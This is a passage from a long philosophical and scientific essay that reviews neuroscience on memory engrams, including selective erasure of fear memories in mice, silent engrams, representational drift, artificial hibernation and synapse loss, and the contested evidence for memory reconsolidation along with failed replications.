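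Because the lessons came so close together, many of the same neurons in the lateral amygdala took part in both memories. But according to JST (2018), the Japanese agency that funded the work, different neurons in the auditory cortex responded to the two tones. The shared amygdala neurons therefore received signals about the two tones through different synapses.

Abdou and colleagues tagged the auditory neurons for the 7 kHz tone by making them sensitive to light. An injection an hour after the first lesson stopped the tagging, so that it wouldn't also mark neurons from the second. Later, the researchers flashed light on the ends of the tagged neurons' fibers in the amygdala 900 times over 15 minutes, a slow rate that weakens synapses. The mice lost their fear of the 7 kHz tone but kept their fear of the 2 kHz tone.

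The researchers got a similar result with drugs. Just after a mouse had recalled one tone, they injected its amygdala with anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, and a peptide that makes cells break down more of their own proteins. The mouse lost its memory of that tone and kept its memory of the other. This differs from the result for the linked memories of saccharin and the tone, probably because hearing one tone didn't make the mice recall the other.

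A small calculation shows how a shared neuron can serve two memories that are separately erasable. Suppose that its total input is

input = w₇x₇ + w₂x₂

where w₇ and w₂ are the strengths of its synapses for the two tones, and each x is 1 if that tone is playing and 0 if not. Suppose also that the neuron fires when its input is above 3, and that training raised both strengths from 1 to 5. Either tone then makes the neuron fire. If an experimenter returns w₇ to 1, the inputs become

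7 kHz: 1

2 kHz: 5

The neuron no longer responds to the first tone but responds to the second exactly as before. Killing the neuron would have damaged both memories.

Parity therefore depends on whether two memories share synapses as well as cells. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* suggests that the brain benefits from linking related memories through shared neurons while using separate synapses to keep them from interfering with each other.

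The two tones were an easy case, however, because they are nearly two octaves apart and activated mostly different neurons in the auditory cortex. If two tones overlapped as much as "dogs have fur" and "cats have fur" do in Network A, each might activate 100 neurons there, 75 of them shared. Weakening every synapse from the first tone's neurons would then also weaken three quarters of the second tone's input, and the mouse might well lose both fears.

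Even that wouldn't prove the two memories were inseparable. In the two-connection memory, erasing only the information about the train meant lowering one weight and raising the other. Light that weakens every tagged synapse together can't do both. To separate two very similar memories, researchers might have to strengthen some synapses and weaken others, and they would have to know which.

### How much the tests can detect

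Abdou and colleagues compared only two of a mouse's many memories. If almost every neuron serves several memories, removing a fear of one tone might slightly weaken dozens of others, and a test with a second tone would detect little of this. A convincing test would measure many memories before and after the treatment, including some similar to the target. Researchers need to do the same when they edit a single fact in a language model.

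Freezing also reveals little about what a mouse remembers. A mouse that freezes at a tone may expect a shock, remember the box where the shock happened, or just feel afraid. In Abdou's experiment, both memories led to the same behavior, so the shared neurons may have signaled only danger. The mice may have lost only the connection between one tone and that signal. As Gallistel objected, a bare association is not a fact, whereas Henry's belief about his keys represents where they are.

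Some experiments use more informative behavior. Mice usually spend longer exploring an object that has moved than one that hasn't, but after brief training they forget where the objects were and show no preference a day later. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, researchers tagged cells during such training and reactivated their connections with light the next day. The mice then explored the moved object more, which fear can't explain. To do this, they needed some information about where the object had been. Removing one such memory while keeping the memory of another object's location would come much closer to Henry's case than removing a fear of a tone.

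### Losing a memory or losing access to it

The forgotten object locations raise a doubt about every claim to have erased a memory. The mice's behavior showed that they had forgotten, but experiments with light showed that some of the memory remained. In *Memory and Optogenetic Intervention* (2018), Robins discusses this problem using Semon's distinction between the engram and *ecphory*, the process by which a cue activates the engram. An ordinary memory test depends on both. If a mouse doesn't freeze at a tone, the engram may be gone, or the tone may no longer activate it. Researchers can test the two separately by using light to activate the engram without the usual cue.

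*The first two decades of CREB-memory research* describes an experiment in which Yu Zhou and colleagues, like Han, used CREB to direct a fear memory to particular neurons in the amygdala. They temporarily silenced those neurons, whereas Han killed them. The mice showed less fear while the neurons were silent and normal fear without the silencing drug. Both treatments looked like forgetting on the day of the test, but only killing the neurons produced a lasting loss.

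Part of a memory can also survive a drug that causes amnesia. *Long‐Term Memory Engrams From Development to Adulthood* (Yu and DeNardo, 2025) describes a 2015 experiment in which Ryan and colleagues gave mice anisomycin after shocking them in a box. The drug prevented the usual strengthening of synapses in the tagged cells. The mice later showed little fear of the box, but they froze when the researchers activated the tagged cells with light. Researchers use the term *silent engram* for an engram that light can activate but natural cues cannot. In later work, light still brought back the fear eight days after training.

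Ordinary forgetting can leave silent engrams too. Mice, like people, forget much of what happens to them in infancy. In the infant engram experiment, researchers tagged cells when mice received shocks at 17 days old. At 63 days, after the mice had forgotten the shocks, the researchers used light to activate those cells. The mice froze only while the light was on. Mice that had never received shocks did not freeze, even though the researchers had tagged just as many of their cells.

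The anisomycin results seemed to show that a memory doesn't need stronger synapses. In *What is memory?*, a 2016 collection, Michele Pignatelli, Ryan and Susumu Tonegawa argue that the pattern of connections between engram cells stores the information. On this view, strengthening the connections helps the mouse retrieve a memory that the pattern already holds.

*Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation*, published in January 2026 by researchers at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, examined synapses between engram cells in the hippocampus and engram cells in the amygdala. After mice learned to fear a box, these synapses became more numerous and their spines grew larger. Synapses between engram cells and other cells hardly changed.

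Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells as a Key Condition* reports that blocking protein synthesis once, right after training, mostly prevented the spines from growing larger but left most of the new synapses. The mice remembered poorly on their own, but light still made them freeze. Blocking it repeatedly prevented both the spine growth and the new synapses, and light no longer worked well either. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* found the same loss of both kinds of recall with a more thorough block, and suggests the same explanation.

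A silent engram may be a memory whose new synapses have formed but lack their full strength, and blocking both the formation and the strengthening may keep the memory from lasting. The evidence is mostly correlational, since the drugs affect many processes in a cell, and it comes from the first days after learning. Yu and DeNardo describe a study that reconstructed synapses in the hippocampus a week after training and found that engram cells connected mainly to cells outside the engram.

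Recovery by light may also exaggerate how much of a memory remains. The tag records which cells were active during training, and the experimenter uses it to choose which cells to activate. A mouse's brain could have lost the information about which cells belonged together and still respond when the experimenter supplied it. Mice that never received shocks don't freeze under the light, so the shocks must have left some lasting change. But that change could be only a path from the tagged cells to the cells that cause freezing. In silent engrams, blocking the tagged cells' connections to the cells they act on stopped the light from causing freezing, while blocking the connections into the tagged cells did not.

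These results matter for parity because a network could lose access to one item even if its storage were completely superposed. Someone could put a filter in front of Network A that blocked only the input for "dogs have fur". The network would stop giving that one answer, but its weights would not change. Similarly, if researchers had only blocked the path from one cue to a mouse's memory, they would not have shown that the memory was stored separately.

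Abdou and colleagues used mice with a single fear memory to test whether the treatment removed the memory or only stopped the tone from triggering it. After anisomycin alone, the mice lost some of their fear of the tone, but light could still make them freeze. After anisomycin combined with the peptide, neither the tone nor the light made them freeze. Directly activating the tagged amygdala cells, in groups of ten mice, didn't cause freezing either. The combined treatment therefore seems to have removed the memory itself, and the same treatment could remove one of two memories and spare the other.

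The experiment that weakened synapses with light is harder to classify. The tone reaches the fear memory through the synapses between the auditory neurons and the amygdala, so weakening them resembles adding a filter. But training had made the tone frightening by strengthening those same synapses. Returning them to their earlier strength undoes what the mouse learned, whereas a filter leaves everything a network has learned in place. If those synapses stored the fear of the 7 kHz tone, that fear was functionally discrete by the 1990 paper's standard, even though it shared its amygdala neurons with another fear.

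## Whether a memory lasts while its cells and synapses change

Most of the memories that researchers have erased or reactivated in mice were only days old, whereas a standing belief can last for decades. In Network A, information lasts because the weights stay the same once training ends, but brains keep changing. Dendritic spines appear and disappear, and the neurons that respond to a familiar place this week may not respond to it next month. Recalling a memory may change it too. If a person still believes what she learned about kangaroos at school, something about her brain must explain why, but it may not be an unchanged set of cells or synapses.

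### Different cells for the same place

Much of the evidence comes from *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, trained mice to run back and forth on a track and recorded thousands of neurons in ten sessions over 45 days. A different set of cells represented the track each day, and the sets for any two days overlapped by only about 15 to 25 per cent. But the shared cells still fired at the same spots, and they were enough to represent the mouse's position accurately weeks later.

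Fewer cells keep signaling location through a whole experiment. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* reports that only about 7 per cent of cells were active on every day of recording. About a fifth of those, or roughly 1.5 per cent of all the cells, also signaled location every day. *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment* reports that 4 per cent of 803 cells followed for eight days signaled location in every session. Most of the others were still active, since 88 per cent of cells were active on any given day. Many of the cells that still signaled location now signaled a different spot, which doesn't fit well with what Ziv and colleagues found.

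In this gradual change, which neuroscientists call *representational drift*, different neurons come to respond to the same thing while behavior stays the same. It also occurs in the cortex. Driscoll and colleagues (2017) found it in the parietal cortex of mice that had learned to navigate a virtual maze, and Schoonover and colleagues (2021) found it in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (Zaki and Cai, 2024) describes how responses to odors there drifted over a month, even when a mouse had learned that an odor came with a shock.

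A little evidence comes from brain scans of people. In *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* (2025), researchers trained software to identify what a person was tasting from activity in the insula, a region of cortex involved in taste. The software did worse when the training and test scans came from different days, but the drop was only just statistically significant, and there was no significant drop for odors. Brain scans also average over many neurons, so they can't show whether individual cells changed what they responded to.

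Drift doesn't happen everywhere. The olfactory bulb, which sends smell signals to the piriform cortex, gains new neurons throughout life in rodents. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* reports that these cells constantly change the bulb's wiring. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that individual bulb neurons' responses to odors stayed relatively stable over six months, despite this rewiring. So responses in the piriform cortex can drift even when the signals it receives from the bulb are fairly steady.

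Some apparent drift may also come from changes in behavior. Zaki and Cai describe a study of flying bats in which hippocampal activity seemed to drift until the researchers compared only flights along the same path. In part of the motor cortex, activity changed while mice learned a task and stabilized once they had mastered it. Zaki and Cai add that in two studies of hippocampal drift, the mice ran along a familiar track with water at both ends, so they hardly needed their memories. A mouse that had to remember where the water was might show less drift. If Gallistel is right that molecules inside cells store memories, firing could drift while the stored item stayed the same.

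### How changing activity can give the same answer

Even if drift is real, the cells that receive these signals may not notice any difference. Suppose that a neuron makes a mouse freeze when its total input is above 5, and that it adds up the activity of three place cells:

input = a₁ + a₂ + 2a₃

The third cell has a stronger connection, so its activity counts twice. In the first week, the cells' activity is 4, 2 and 1 when the mouse is in a box where it received shocks, and 1, 1 and 0 when it is in a safe box:

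dangerous box: 4 + 2 + 2 = 8

safe box: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2

A month later, the first cell has stopped responding to either box. The cells' activity is now 0, 2 and 3 in the dangerous box, and 0, 0 and 1 in the safe one:

dangerous box: 0 + 2 + 6 = 8

safe box: 0 + 0 + 2 = 2

The mouse still freezes in the right box, although none of the connections has changed. In general, a change in activity has no effect on the total if

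Δ₁ + Δ₂ + 2Δ₃ = 0

where each Δ is the change in one cell's activity. With three cells, activity can vary in two independent ways without changing this total. With a thousand cells it could vary in 999 ways. But other neurons may add up the same cells' activity with different weights, and each of their totals that also has to stay the same removes one of these ways. If three neurons with suitably different weights all depended on the same three cells, any drift would change at least one total.

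So a population can drift more freely if its cells far outnumber the uses the rest of the brain has for them. Purely random drift would still change the total eventually. If the third cell's activity in the dangerous box had risen only to 2, the total would have fallen to 6. The receiving neuron could restore it to 8 by increasing the weight of that connection from 2 to 3, but then the connections would be drifting too, and something would have to keep adjusting them to match the changes in the cells.

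Practice could correct for drift, since a mouse that visits the box again gets another chance to learn. Sleep might help too. Zaki and Cai describe how resting animals reactivate patterns of activity from earlier experiences, and how disrupting this impairs later memory, but it is unclear whether reactivation also corrects for drift. The results of Ziv and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, at least over several weeks, which is that many cells carry the same information and enough of them stay the same that changes in the others don't matter. That explanation works less well where the remaining cells also change what they signal.

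When researchers work out a mouse's position from the activity of its neurons, they show that the neurons carry this information, but not that any other part of the mouse's brain extracts it in the same way.

### Changes after learning

Memories may also come to depend on different regions of the brain. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, H.M. could not form new memories of events and had trouble recalling recent events, but he could still recall older ones. Many neuroscientists concluded that memories depend on the hippocampus at first and come to depend on the cortex over weeks or years, although they still disagree about whether the hippocampus ever becomes unnecessary.

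*Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation* (Tomé, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that shows such a shift in mice. Over about 12 days, engram cells in the prefrontal cortex went from silent to active, meaning that ordinary cues could now reactivate them. Engram cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, went from active to silent. But the cortex must store something from the start, rather than simply receiving a finished memory from the hippocampus, because Zaki and Cai report that if researchers block activity in the cortex during learning, mice remember normally at first but do worse weeks later.

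Tomé and colleagues found that engrams can change within hours. They began with a computer model of 4,096 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and 1,024 inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. The model learned one stimulus and then reactivated it over a simulated day. Many neurons left the engram and others joined it. Immediately after training, the engram also responded to new stimuli. A day later, it responded strongly only to the learned stimulus, because stronger inhibition had silenced neurons that responded weakly to that stimulus.

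Mice changed in a similar way. One hour and five hours after getting shocks in a box, they froze about as much in a harmless box as in the original. From 12 hours on, they froze more in the original. Over the same period, a shrinking share of the cells active during training became active again at recall. When the researchers suppressed one type of inhibitory neuron for several hours after training, the mice still couldn't tell the two boxes apart 12 or more hours later.

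Tomé and colleagues also recorded 461 cells in four mice. How well a mouse distinguished the boxes correlated with how well its engram cells did when the researchers identified the engram afresh at each stage, but not when they used the engram cells from training. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the changing engram, because the researchers chose its cells using some of the same recordings they then tested it on.

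Those recordings don't show whether any of the original engram lasts. The overlap between the engrams at different times was not significantly greater than chance, but four mice are too few for a firm conclusion. Other experiments in the same paper suggest that some of the original engram does last. A day after training, the original cells were more likely to be active when mice returned to the box than when they stayed in their home cages, and switching those cells on with light still made mice freeze.

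For the parity argument, the most interesting finding is that the memory became more specific while its cells were changing. The distinction between the two boxes grew clearer, even though turnover might be expected to blur memories together. This doesn't show that the memory of one box could be forgotten alone, but a memory that only cues from one box can activate is closer to the kind of belief that Clouseau could use while another stayed idle.

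### Mice that lost half their synapses

Drift and turnover are gradual, so a memory might survive them as long as most of its synapses are in place at any one time. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a large share of the synapses disappears at once.

Some animals lose many synapses when they hibernate. To produce a similar state in laboratory mice, the researchers used a method that Takeshi Sakurai's group introduced in 2020. It switches on a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control body temperature, and the mouse's temperature and metabolism drop sharply. According to *FROZEN MEMORIES*, a summary of related research, the method lets researchers control precisely when the state begins.

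In one experiment, the mice learned that a particular box meant a mild shock. In another, they learned where to find sugar pellets in a maze. They then spent two days in artificial hibernation. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* reports that the hippocampus began losing synapses within 30 minutes and had lost more than half of them within 24 hours. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) adds that hippocampal neurons fired about 70 per cent less often.

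When the mice woke up, they froze in the box where they had received shocks and found the food as easily as before. In some tests they did better than before. Place cells in the hippocampus also kept their earlier patterns, which makes it less likely that the mice were relying entirely on copies of these memories elsewhere in the brain.

Many of the lost spines grew back. They often reappeared at the same places on the dendrites, according to the paper as quoted by GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. Their size before hibernation made no difference to whether they disappeared. This is surprising because learning tends to make spines larger, and many neuroscientists had assumed that large, stable spines preserve memories.

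To find out which synapses survived, Lin and colleagues labeled those that connected engram cells to each other and examined them with an electron microscope. Two arrangements were more likely than others to last:

- clusters, in which several of the labeled synapses lay close together on a dendrite and received signals from different neurons;
- *multi-synaptic boutons*, in which one neuron's terminal contacts several spines, often on different cells.

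Lin and colleagues compared these mice with others that spent a long time under anesthesia and also received a drug that prevents synapses from strengthening. The second group also lost many synapses, but their clusters broke up and the mice no longer remembered. This suggests that the arrangement of synapses matters more than their number.

This evidence doesn't prove that the clusters preserve the memory, and Lin told GEN that the researchers have not yet shown a causal link. One group of mice had hibernated, while the other had received an anesthetic and a drug that could have damaged memory in some way other than by breaking up clusters. Clusters might survive just because hibernation is gentler on every part of a neuron, including whatever stores the memory. Electron microscopy also requires tissue from dead animals, so the researchers couldn't follow individual clusters through hibernation.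 Even if mice have as many clusters after hibernation as before, some may have disappeared while others formed. To show that the clusters matter, someone would have to break them up, leave the scattered synapses alone and see whether the mice forget. Kazumasa Tanaka, who led the research, hopes to manipulate the clusters in future experiments.

The improvement in some tests probably has a different explanation. Mice can naturally enter *torpor*, a shorter state of low body temperature and metabolism. *Torpor enhances synaptic strength and restores memory performance* reports that a single episode didn't cause mice to lose synapses but did improve their memory of a place where they had received shocks. The improvement therefore doesn't require synapse loss, and something else about these states may strengthen memories.

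Memories also survive natural hibernation. In *Memory on ice*, Columbian ground squirrels learned a maze and then hibernated for nine months. On their first attempt afterwards, they outperformed squirrels new to the maze, which needed at least five attempts to match them. The experiment tested only behavior, so it can't show which synapses the squirrels kept.

Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, labeled cells that were active while mice learned, then reconstructed tiny pieces of the hippocampus in three dimensions. The labeled cells showed no strong preference for connecting to each other. They had gained connections through multi-synaptic boutons, which each contact several spines, whether or not the receiving cells had also been active during learning. Researchers had already linked such boutons to learning.

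Together, the two studies make it more plausible that these boutons play a part in memory, since the boutons become more common with learning and tend to survive hibernation. The studies aren't fully independent, though. *Kazumasa Z. Tanaka*, OIST's page about the laboratory behind the hibernation research, lists Uytiepo as an author of an earlier version of the hibernation paper. The findings also make it harder to argue that each memory has its own set of boutons, because a bouton that contacts cells outside the engram may help to store other memories too.

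### What has to last

Some memory researchers have concluded that the traditional idea of an engram is wrong. In 2007, Lynn Nadel wrote of "the demise of the fixed trace", and Alcino Silva urged neuroscientists to reject the "consolidation dogma", the idea that a memory becomes permanent once it has stabilized. On this view, remembering depends on processes that never stop, so the brain never stores a memory as a finished item.

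Robins (2020) disagrees. In *Fixed Engrams and Neural Dynamics*, she argues that engrams are compatible with constant change in the brain, and that the evidence at most requires neuroscientists to revise their account of how the brain implements them. Similarly, the word processor's scattered sentences would survive if the computer moved them all to new addresses.

Most specialists seem to hold a position between the extremes. For The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, eight scientists answered questions about whether memories depend on stable synapses or drifting activity. All of them accepted that drift is real, and none thought either extreme was right. The article compares drift to the ship of Theseus, which stayed the same ship in the old puzzle although its owners gradually replaced every plank. That comparison fits slow turnover better than the hibernating mice, which lost more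 than half their synapses in a day.

Robins's position seems right, but it needs a limit. If any change could count as a change in implementation, no discovery about the brain could show that an engram had gone. A reasonable requirement is that the brain's current state must depend on what the experience left behind. A memory meets this requirement if surviving clusters guide the regrowth of the lost spines, but not if the spines grow back at random and the mouse learns about the box again from new shocks. Andonovski sets a similar condition for mental files.

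By this standard, the belief about kangaroos could last for decades without any one physical part lasting that long. Each state of the person's brain would only have to produce a later state that still carries the information. Commonsense psychology is consistent with this, because people who say she still believes what she learned at school are not making a claim about her synapses.

Whether a memory lasts is also a separate question from whether it is functionally discrete. Network A's weights stay fixed but aren't discrete, while the word processor's sentences could move around and still be discrete. So neither drift nor a stable pattern of connections by itself determines how much brains resemble Network A.

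The surviving pattern is discrete only if different memories have different patterns. The hibernation study didn't test this, and there is some reason to expect memories to share patterns, because Sehgal and colleagues found that linked memories use neighboring spines. They studied a different region, but if the hippocampus works the same way, one cluster could contain synapses from two memories. To test this, researchers could teach mice to fear two similar boxes, break up the clusters for one and see whether the mice still fear the other. They would have to find the clusters in use at the time of the experiment, because cells tagged on the day of learning might lead them to synapses that the memory no longer uses.

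## Whether recall rewrites a memory

Cells and synapses change whether or not an animal uses its memories, but using a memory may change it too. Many neuroscientists think that recalling a settled memory can make it unstable for a few hours, after which the brain has to stabilize it again, a process called *reconsolidation*. The parity reply holds that brains overlap their memories and rewrite them at recall, and reconsolidation is the basis for the second claim. If every use of a belief rewrites its record, perhaps nothing in a person's head lasts long enough to be the belief.

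### From recall to restabilizing

On the usual account, a cue brings back a memory, and the synapses that store it then become unstable, apparently because cells break down some of their own proteins. For several hours, the memory can weaken, strengthen, or take in new information. Cells then make new proteins, and the synapses become stable again.

The first evidence came from a 1968 experiment by Misanin and colleagues, which *Memory Reconsolidation or Updating Consolidation?* (2007) describes. Rats got used to drinking from a bottle in a box and then learned that a sound came before a shock to the feet. Frightened rats lick less, so the researchers measured fear by how much the licking slowed when the sound came on. One group had only this training and was afraid of the sound. A second group received an electroconvulsive shock, a current through the brain that causes a seizure, right after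 training and remembered poorly. A third group heard the sound a day later, when the memory should have been stable, and received the electroconvulsive shock just afterward. These rats also remembered poorly. A fourth group received the electroconvulsive shock a day later without hearing the sound first, and their memory was unharmed.

Other researchers at first failed to replicate this, and few followed it up until Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) tried a more precise treatment. They taught rats to fear a tone, played it again the next day, and then injected the amygdala with anisomycin to block protein synthesis. A day later, these rats froze less at the tone than rats that had not received the drug. Fear that was 14 days old was just as vulnerable. The drug had no effect unless the rats had heard the tone again first, so it hadn't simply damaged the amygdala. It also had no effect when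 injected six hours after the tone, which suggests that the memory had become stable again by then.

If recall makes synapses unstable by breaking down proteins, then preventing the breakdown should protect a memory from anisomycin. *Activity Dependent Protein Degradation Is Critical for the Formation and Stability* reports this result for fear memories in the amygdala. This mechanism may also explain why Abdou and colleagues removed a fear more completely when they combined anisomycin with a peptide that speeds up protein breakdown.

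Recall can also strengthen a memory. In *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation*, Fukushima, Zhang and colleagues (2014) found that mice became more fearful after recalling a place where they had received a shock, as long as they didn't learn from the reminder that the place was now safe. This strengthening also required protein breakdown.

Reconsolidation, the restabilizing of a memory after recall, differs from the original storage. In one task and brain region, Lee and colleagues found that first storing a memory required a growth factor called BDNF but not zif268, a protein that controls the activity of genes. Reconsolidation required zif268 but not BDNF.

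### When recall leaves a memory alone

Even in experiments that support reconsolidation, recall doesn't always make a memory vulnerable. One reason is that a reminder can also teach the animal something new. If a rat that has learned to fear a tone hears it many times without a shock, it gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call *extinction*. According to Zaki and Cai, researchers still disagree about whether extinction undoes the original learning or adds a second memory that suppresses the fear.

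Pedreira and Maldonado separated the two effects of a reminder in crabs. A crab runs from an object that passes overhead, but after many passes in one place, it freezes instead, though only in that place. They put trained crabs back there without the object and gave them a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The drug weakened the original memory when the reminder lasted 5 minutes. When the reminder lasted 60 minutes, long enough for extinction, the drug impaired the new learning and did not affect the original memory.

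A memory's age and strength also affect whether it can be disrupted after recall. In several experiments, drugs given after recall disrupted recent memories but not older ones. Suzuki and colleagues could disrupt old and strong memories this way, but only after a longer reminder.

A memory may also stay stable if recall brings nothing new. In a water maze, rats learn to swim to a platform hidden under the surface. *Memory Reconsolidation or Updating Consolidation?* describes an experiment in which some rats trained for three days and others for five. A week later, the researchers put them back in the maze and gave them a drug that blocks the storage of new memories. The drug impaired only the rats that had trained for three days. Those that had trained for five presumably had little left to learn. Similarly, Richard Morris and colleagues found that anisomycin after recall impaired memory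 if the platform had moved every day during training, but not if it had stayed in one place.

*Memory Reconsolidation or Updating Consolidation?* concludes that the brain destabilizes a memory only partly, and does so in order to add to it. It cites an experiment in which rats gradually learned that a saccharin solution was safe. Anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, weakened this memory less and less as the rats' drinking levelled off, and eventually had no effect. When the researchers then gave the rats a reason to dislike the taste, the process that depended on new protein started again.

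These limits are plausible, and some come from well-designed comparisons, but they make the theory harder to refute. When a treatment after recall has no effect, a defender can say that the memory was too old or too strong, or that the reminder was too short, too long or too familiar. A fair test therefore has to use conditions in which earlier researchers reported an effect.

At most, the experiments support the claim that recall sometimes makes part of a memory changeable, especially when there is something to learn, so the phrase "brains rewrite memories at recall" is an exaggeration.

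### Fear, lists and stories in people

Anisomycin is too toxic for people, so researchers have looked for gentler ways to interfere with a recalled memory. Marie Monfils and colleagues had reported that rats' fear of a tone didn't come back if they heard the tone once and began extinction training between 10 minutes and an hour later. Schiller and colleagues (2010) tried this with people. As *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* describes, participants saw colored squares on a screen and learned that some came with a mild shock to the wrist. The researchers measured fear by the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises when a person sweats.

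The next day, all the participants saw the squares repeatedly without shocks. *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* reports that one group had received a single reminder 10 minutes earlier, another six hours earlier, and a third not at all. A day later, fear had returned in the second and third groups but not in the first. Apparently the first group had updated the old memory to record that the squares were safe, rather than storing this in a new memory alongside it.

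Memory for a list of objects is closer to ordinary knowledge than a fear memory is. *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans* describes an experiment in which Almut Hupbach and colleagues had people memorize a set of objects. On a later day, the researchers reminded some of them of that session before they learned a second set. Those who had been reminded often included objects from the second set when they later tried to recall the first.

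Such mistakes could mean that the second set had entered the memory of the first, or that people stored the two sets separately and forgot which object came from which. *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation* gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. When people learned the second set without trying to, they made the mistakes with or without a reminder of the first, although the reminder did make a difference when they learned the second set deliberately.

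*New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories* (Schwabe and Wolf, 2009) tested people's memories of events from their own lives. Participants recalled some neutral and some emotional experiences and then memorized a story. A week later, their memory was worse for the neutral experiences but not for the emotional ones. Memorizing the story without first recalling the experiences had no effect.

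Kroes and colleagues (2014) ran the human experiment most like those with rats, in patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy for depression. The patients learned two emotional stories, and the researchers reminded them of one just before a treatment. A day later, the patients remembered that story worse than the other. Since each patient learned both stories and received the same treatment, a general effect on memory can't explain the difference.

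### Failures to replicate

Several later attempts to find these effects have failed. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* (Luyten, Schnell and colleagues, 2021), rats learned to fear a tone, heard it again and then received one of four drugs: anisomycin, two other drugs that interfere with protein synthesis, or propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline and is safe for people. Seven experiments, with 5 to 14 rats per group, showed no loss of fear. The combined data were about ten times as likely if the drugs had no effect as if they caused amnesia.

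These experiments used recent memories and the usual kind of reminder, so the known limits on reconsolidation don't easily explain the failure. One experiment used exactly the same procedure as an earlier study in which propranolol had worked. The dose may not explain the failure either, because the same dose reduced fear in other rats while the drug was active.

The results with the other drugs are harder to interpret. Luyten and colleagues injected them into the body, whereas Nader and colleagues injected anisomycin directly into the amygdala. The drugs did affect the rats, which gained less weight. But when Luyten and colleagues gave one of them, cycloheximide, straight after the original training, the rats became more afraid of the tone rather than less. If the drug didn't prevent the amygdala from storing a new fear, its failure to disrupt an old one is less surprising. It did seem to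 weaken the rats' memory of extinction, though.

Experiments in mice had similar results. *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* reports 12 experiments with different kinds of training and measures of memory. Most used propranolol, and some used anisomycin. At best, mice froze slightly less in a few of the experiments.

The benefit of extinction soon after a reminder has also been hard to replicate. Luyten and Beckers (2017) repeated three of the main rat experiments by Monfils and colleagues as closely as they could, under a plan they had published in advance, and fear returned just as it did after ordinary extinction. *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* reports a rat experiment that also failed to show the expected benefit. A second experiment in the paper varied whether the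 reminder was surprising, which should have mattered if surprise destabilizes a memory, but it made no difference.

In people, the evidence for the effect that Schiller and colleagues reported is now weak. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, from July 2026, finds that only a minority of later studies have replicated it. The failures include a preregistered replication by Chalkia and colleagues (2020), and not all of them were small studies. In one with 244 participants, fear returned whether or not people had received the reminder.

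*Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* repeated another of Schiller's experiments, in which each person learned to fear two signals and received a reminder of only one. The original had 18 participants. The replication measured skin conductance in 68 people and pupil size in 66, and fear of both signals returned equally. The original report hadn't directly compared the return of fear for the two signals, so its evidence for a difference was indirect.

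Hardwicke and colleagues (2016) tested a well-known claim that people who practice a sequence of finger movements lose some of it if they recall it and then learn another. They ran four replications with 64 people in total and did not find the loss. In three more experiments, 48 people learned sequences that resembled phone numbers or passwords, and recalling a sequence seemed to protect it. *Susceptibility of consolidated procedural memory to interference* found that a new skill could interfere with an old one whether or not people recalled the old one first.

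Newer studies haven't settled the matter. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, published in December 2025, found in experiments with 57, 79 and 75 people that a reminder before extinction reduced the return of fear. But one effect appeared soon after training, probably too soon for restabilizing to explain it, and depended on a part of the prefrontal cortex that people use to control their thoughts. A 2025 study of people with a fear of spiders, *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, found a lasting benefit only if people met a spider again within days of the treatment, which shouldn't have been necessary if the treatment had simply rewritten the fear.

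According to Sierra and colleagues, propranolol gave encouraging results in healthy volunteers but mixed results in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Positive results continue to appear in animals. *Propofol Modulates Fear Memory Reconsolidation by Inhibiting D2 Receptor‐Expressing Neurons*, from October 2026, reports that mice given the anesthetic propofol after recalling a fear were less afraid later, even after further extinction training.

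Some treatments given after recall can probably weaken some memories. The best evidence comes from drugs injected directly into an animal's brain, and the failures of drugs injected elsewhere in the body don't refute it. But the evidence doesn't show that ordinary recall regularly rewrites what people know, so a parity argument that depends on that claim has a poorly supported premise.

### When the memory may still be there

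Even when an experiment succeeds, the memory may still be stored in the brain and the animal may only have trouble retrieving it, as in the erasure experiments. *Re-stepping into the same river* notes that animals often recover from the effects of drugs injected into the brain after recall. A partial recovery could mean that the drug destroyed only part of the memory, but a full recovery suggests that it destroyed none of it.

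One rival account is based on the fact that people and animals often remember better when they are in the same state as when they learned. On this view, a recalled memory takes in whatever is happening at the time, including how a drug makes the animal feel. By the next day the drug has worn off, so the animal's state no longer matches and the memory is harder to retrieve. If this account is right, giving the animal the drug again before the test should bring the memory back.

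Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, tested a version of this idea using people's moods. Participants learned one set of information, later recalled it and learned another, and then took a memory test. In two experiments, the new information affected memory of the old only when people were in the same mood in all three sessions. It is unclear why the change would disappear in a different mood if recall had rewritten the original memory.

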